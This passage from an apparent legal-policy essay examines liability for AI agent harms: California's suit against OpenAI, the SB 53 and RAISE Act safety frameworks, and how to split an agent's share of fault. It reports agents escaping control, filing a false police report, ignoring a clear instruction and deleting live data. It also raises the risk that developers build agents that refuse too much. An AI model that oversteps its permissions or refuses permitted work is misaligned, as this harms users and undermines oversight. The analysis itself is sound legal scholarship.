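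The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. California is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices, make the company give up profits from any unlawful practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could matter far more to a company of its size than penalties of that amount.

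### When a developer's own rules become evidence

California's suit also shows how a developer's statements about safety can create legal obligations. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, it can argue that OpenAI misled the public, regardless of what a reasonable lab would have done.

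A published rule can count against a developer in two ways. It may help to prove negligence, because it is evidence that the developer thought a precaution was worth taking. As a statement to customers, it may also be deceptive if the developer knew that its practice was different. OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec should help it against a claim of deception. The admission would help less against a claim of negligence, because a developer that knows its agent breaks a rule has more reason to add a safeguard.

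Private plaintiffs also refer to these documents. In a complaint about harm from ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law (2025) identifies OpenAI's nonprofit parent as the body responsible for publishing the Model Spec. Four nonprofit organisations have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which agents allegedly acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the spread of such incidents across the industry is a reason to intervene, whereas OpenAI argues that it should not be singled out for a problem other companies share.

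California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The law covers companies with annual revenue of at least 500 million dollars, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, puts the maximum penalty at one million dollars per violation. She quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying of the developers that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

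The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the company's reports on the major models it released afterwards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to assessments it had made under a different internal framework. The Midas Project objects that the other framework doesn't cover loss of control.

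The Midas Project had earlier alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards against misbehaviour that the company's framework called for in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with another capability, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A rule that a company both writes and interprets is a weak constraint unless a regulator or court can hold the company to the rule's ordinary meaning.

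New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. These reports would help courts judge what was foreseeable, since a developer that had reported three similar breakouts could hardly argue that a fourth was unforeseeable.

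Neither law is likely to cover a case like the booking company's, because both are mainly about catastrophic risks. They also give developers more reason to be vague, since a company that commits only to "appropriate evaluation" may never clearly break its promise. Setting minimum contents for the frameworks would reduce that incentive. Courts could also decide for themselves what care requires, as Hand did in the case of the tugs, even if an entire industry has promised less.

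### Whether the law should follow ordinary judgments

The law has good reasons to stay close to what people think. People can follow rules more easily when they match their sense of what is normal and fair, and jurors may resist a legal test that seems absurd. Ordinary judgments about blame and cause also often point to something worth changing. After the Replit deletion, for example, the natural complaint was that an agent had been able to ignore a clear instruction, and the company changed its product in response.

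But ordinary judgments are a poor guide in some court cases. Jurors may exaggerate the causal role of a party that broke an irrelevant rule, as Güver and Kneer fear. In cases where either cause alone would have been enough, the norm effect reverses, so a court that followed ordinary judgments would treat a party more leniently because it had done wrong.

AI agents add a further difficulty because the agent may look like the main cause of a loss but have no money or legal standing. Suppose a loss comes to $100,000 and jurors think the agent was 60 per cent at fault, the developer 25 per cent and the user 15 per cent. The amount the victim receives depends on what the court does with the agent's share.

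| Treatment of the agent's share | Developer pays | User pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays it | $25,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| The others divide it in proportion | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| The developer pays it | $85,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

Under the approach in the first row, the more independent an agent looks, the less its developer owes, so a company could reduce its liability by making its product seem more like a person. Air Canada's argument would have had this result. The second approach avoids this but makes the user liable for part of the agent's fault, even if the user had no control over the agent's behaviour. The third puts the cost on the party that can retrain the agent or build in a block.

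It would make more sense to assign the agent's share of liability to whoever controlled the feature that failed than to always make the developer pay. If the operator had switched off the agent's confirmation prompts, for example, the operator would have replaced a safe default with a dangerous setting. Ordinary judgments about norms are useful here because they concern what each person or company was supposed to do, though they are least useful when they consider only the agent.

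Developers can fairly object that they would sometimes pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. They might respond by building agents that refuse too much, which would waste users' time in ways no court would count. The European Union accepts in its Directive that developers will sometimes pay without being at fault, on the view that only liability without fault can adequately and fairly share the risks of modern technology. A developer can spread the cost of rare accidents across all its customers through its prices, which a single victim usually can't do. The risk of excessive refusals is a reason to keep liability tied to real defects rather than to every bad result.

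On this approach, the developer in the database case would be liable for an agent that deleted live data on a guess, if a reasonable design would have made it check first. The booking company would bear part of its own loss because its engineer had left the permission in place. To decide how large that part should be, a court would need to know whether the developer had told customers to remove such permissions.
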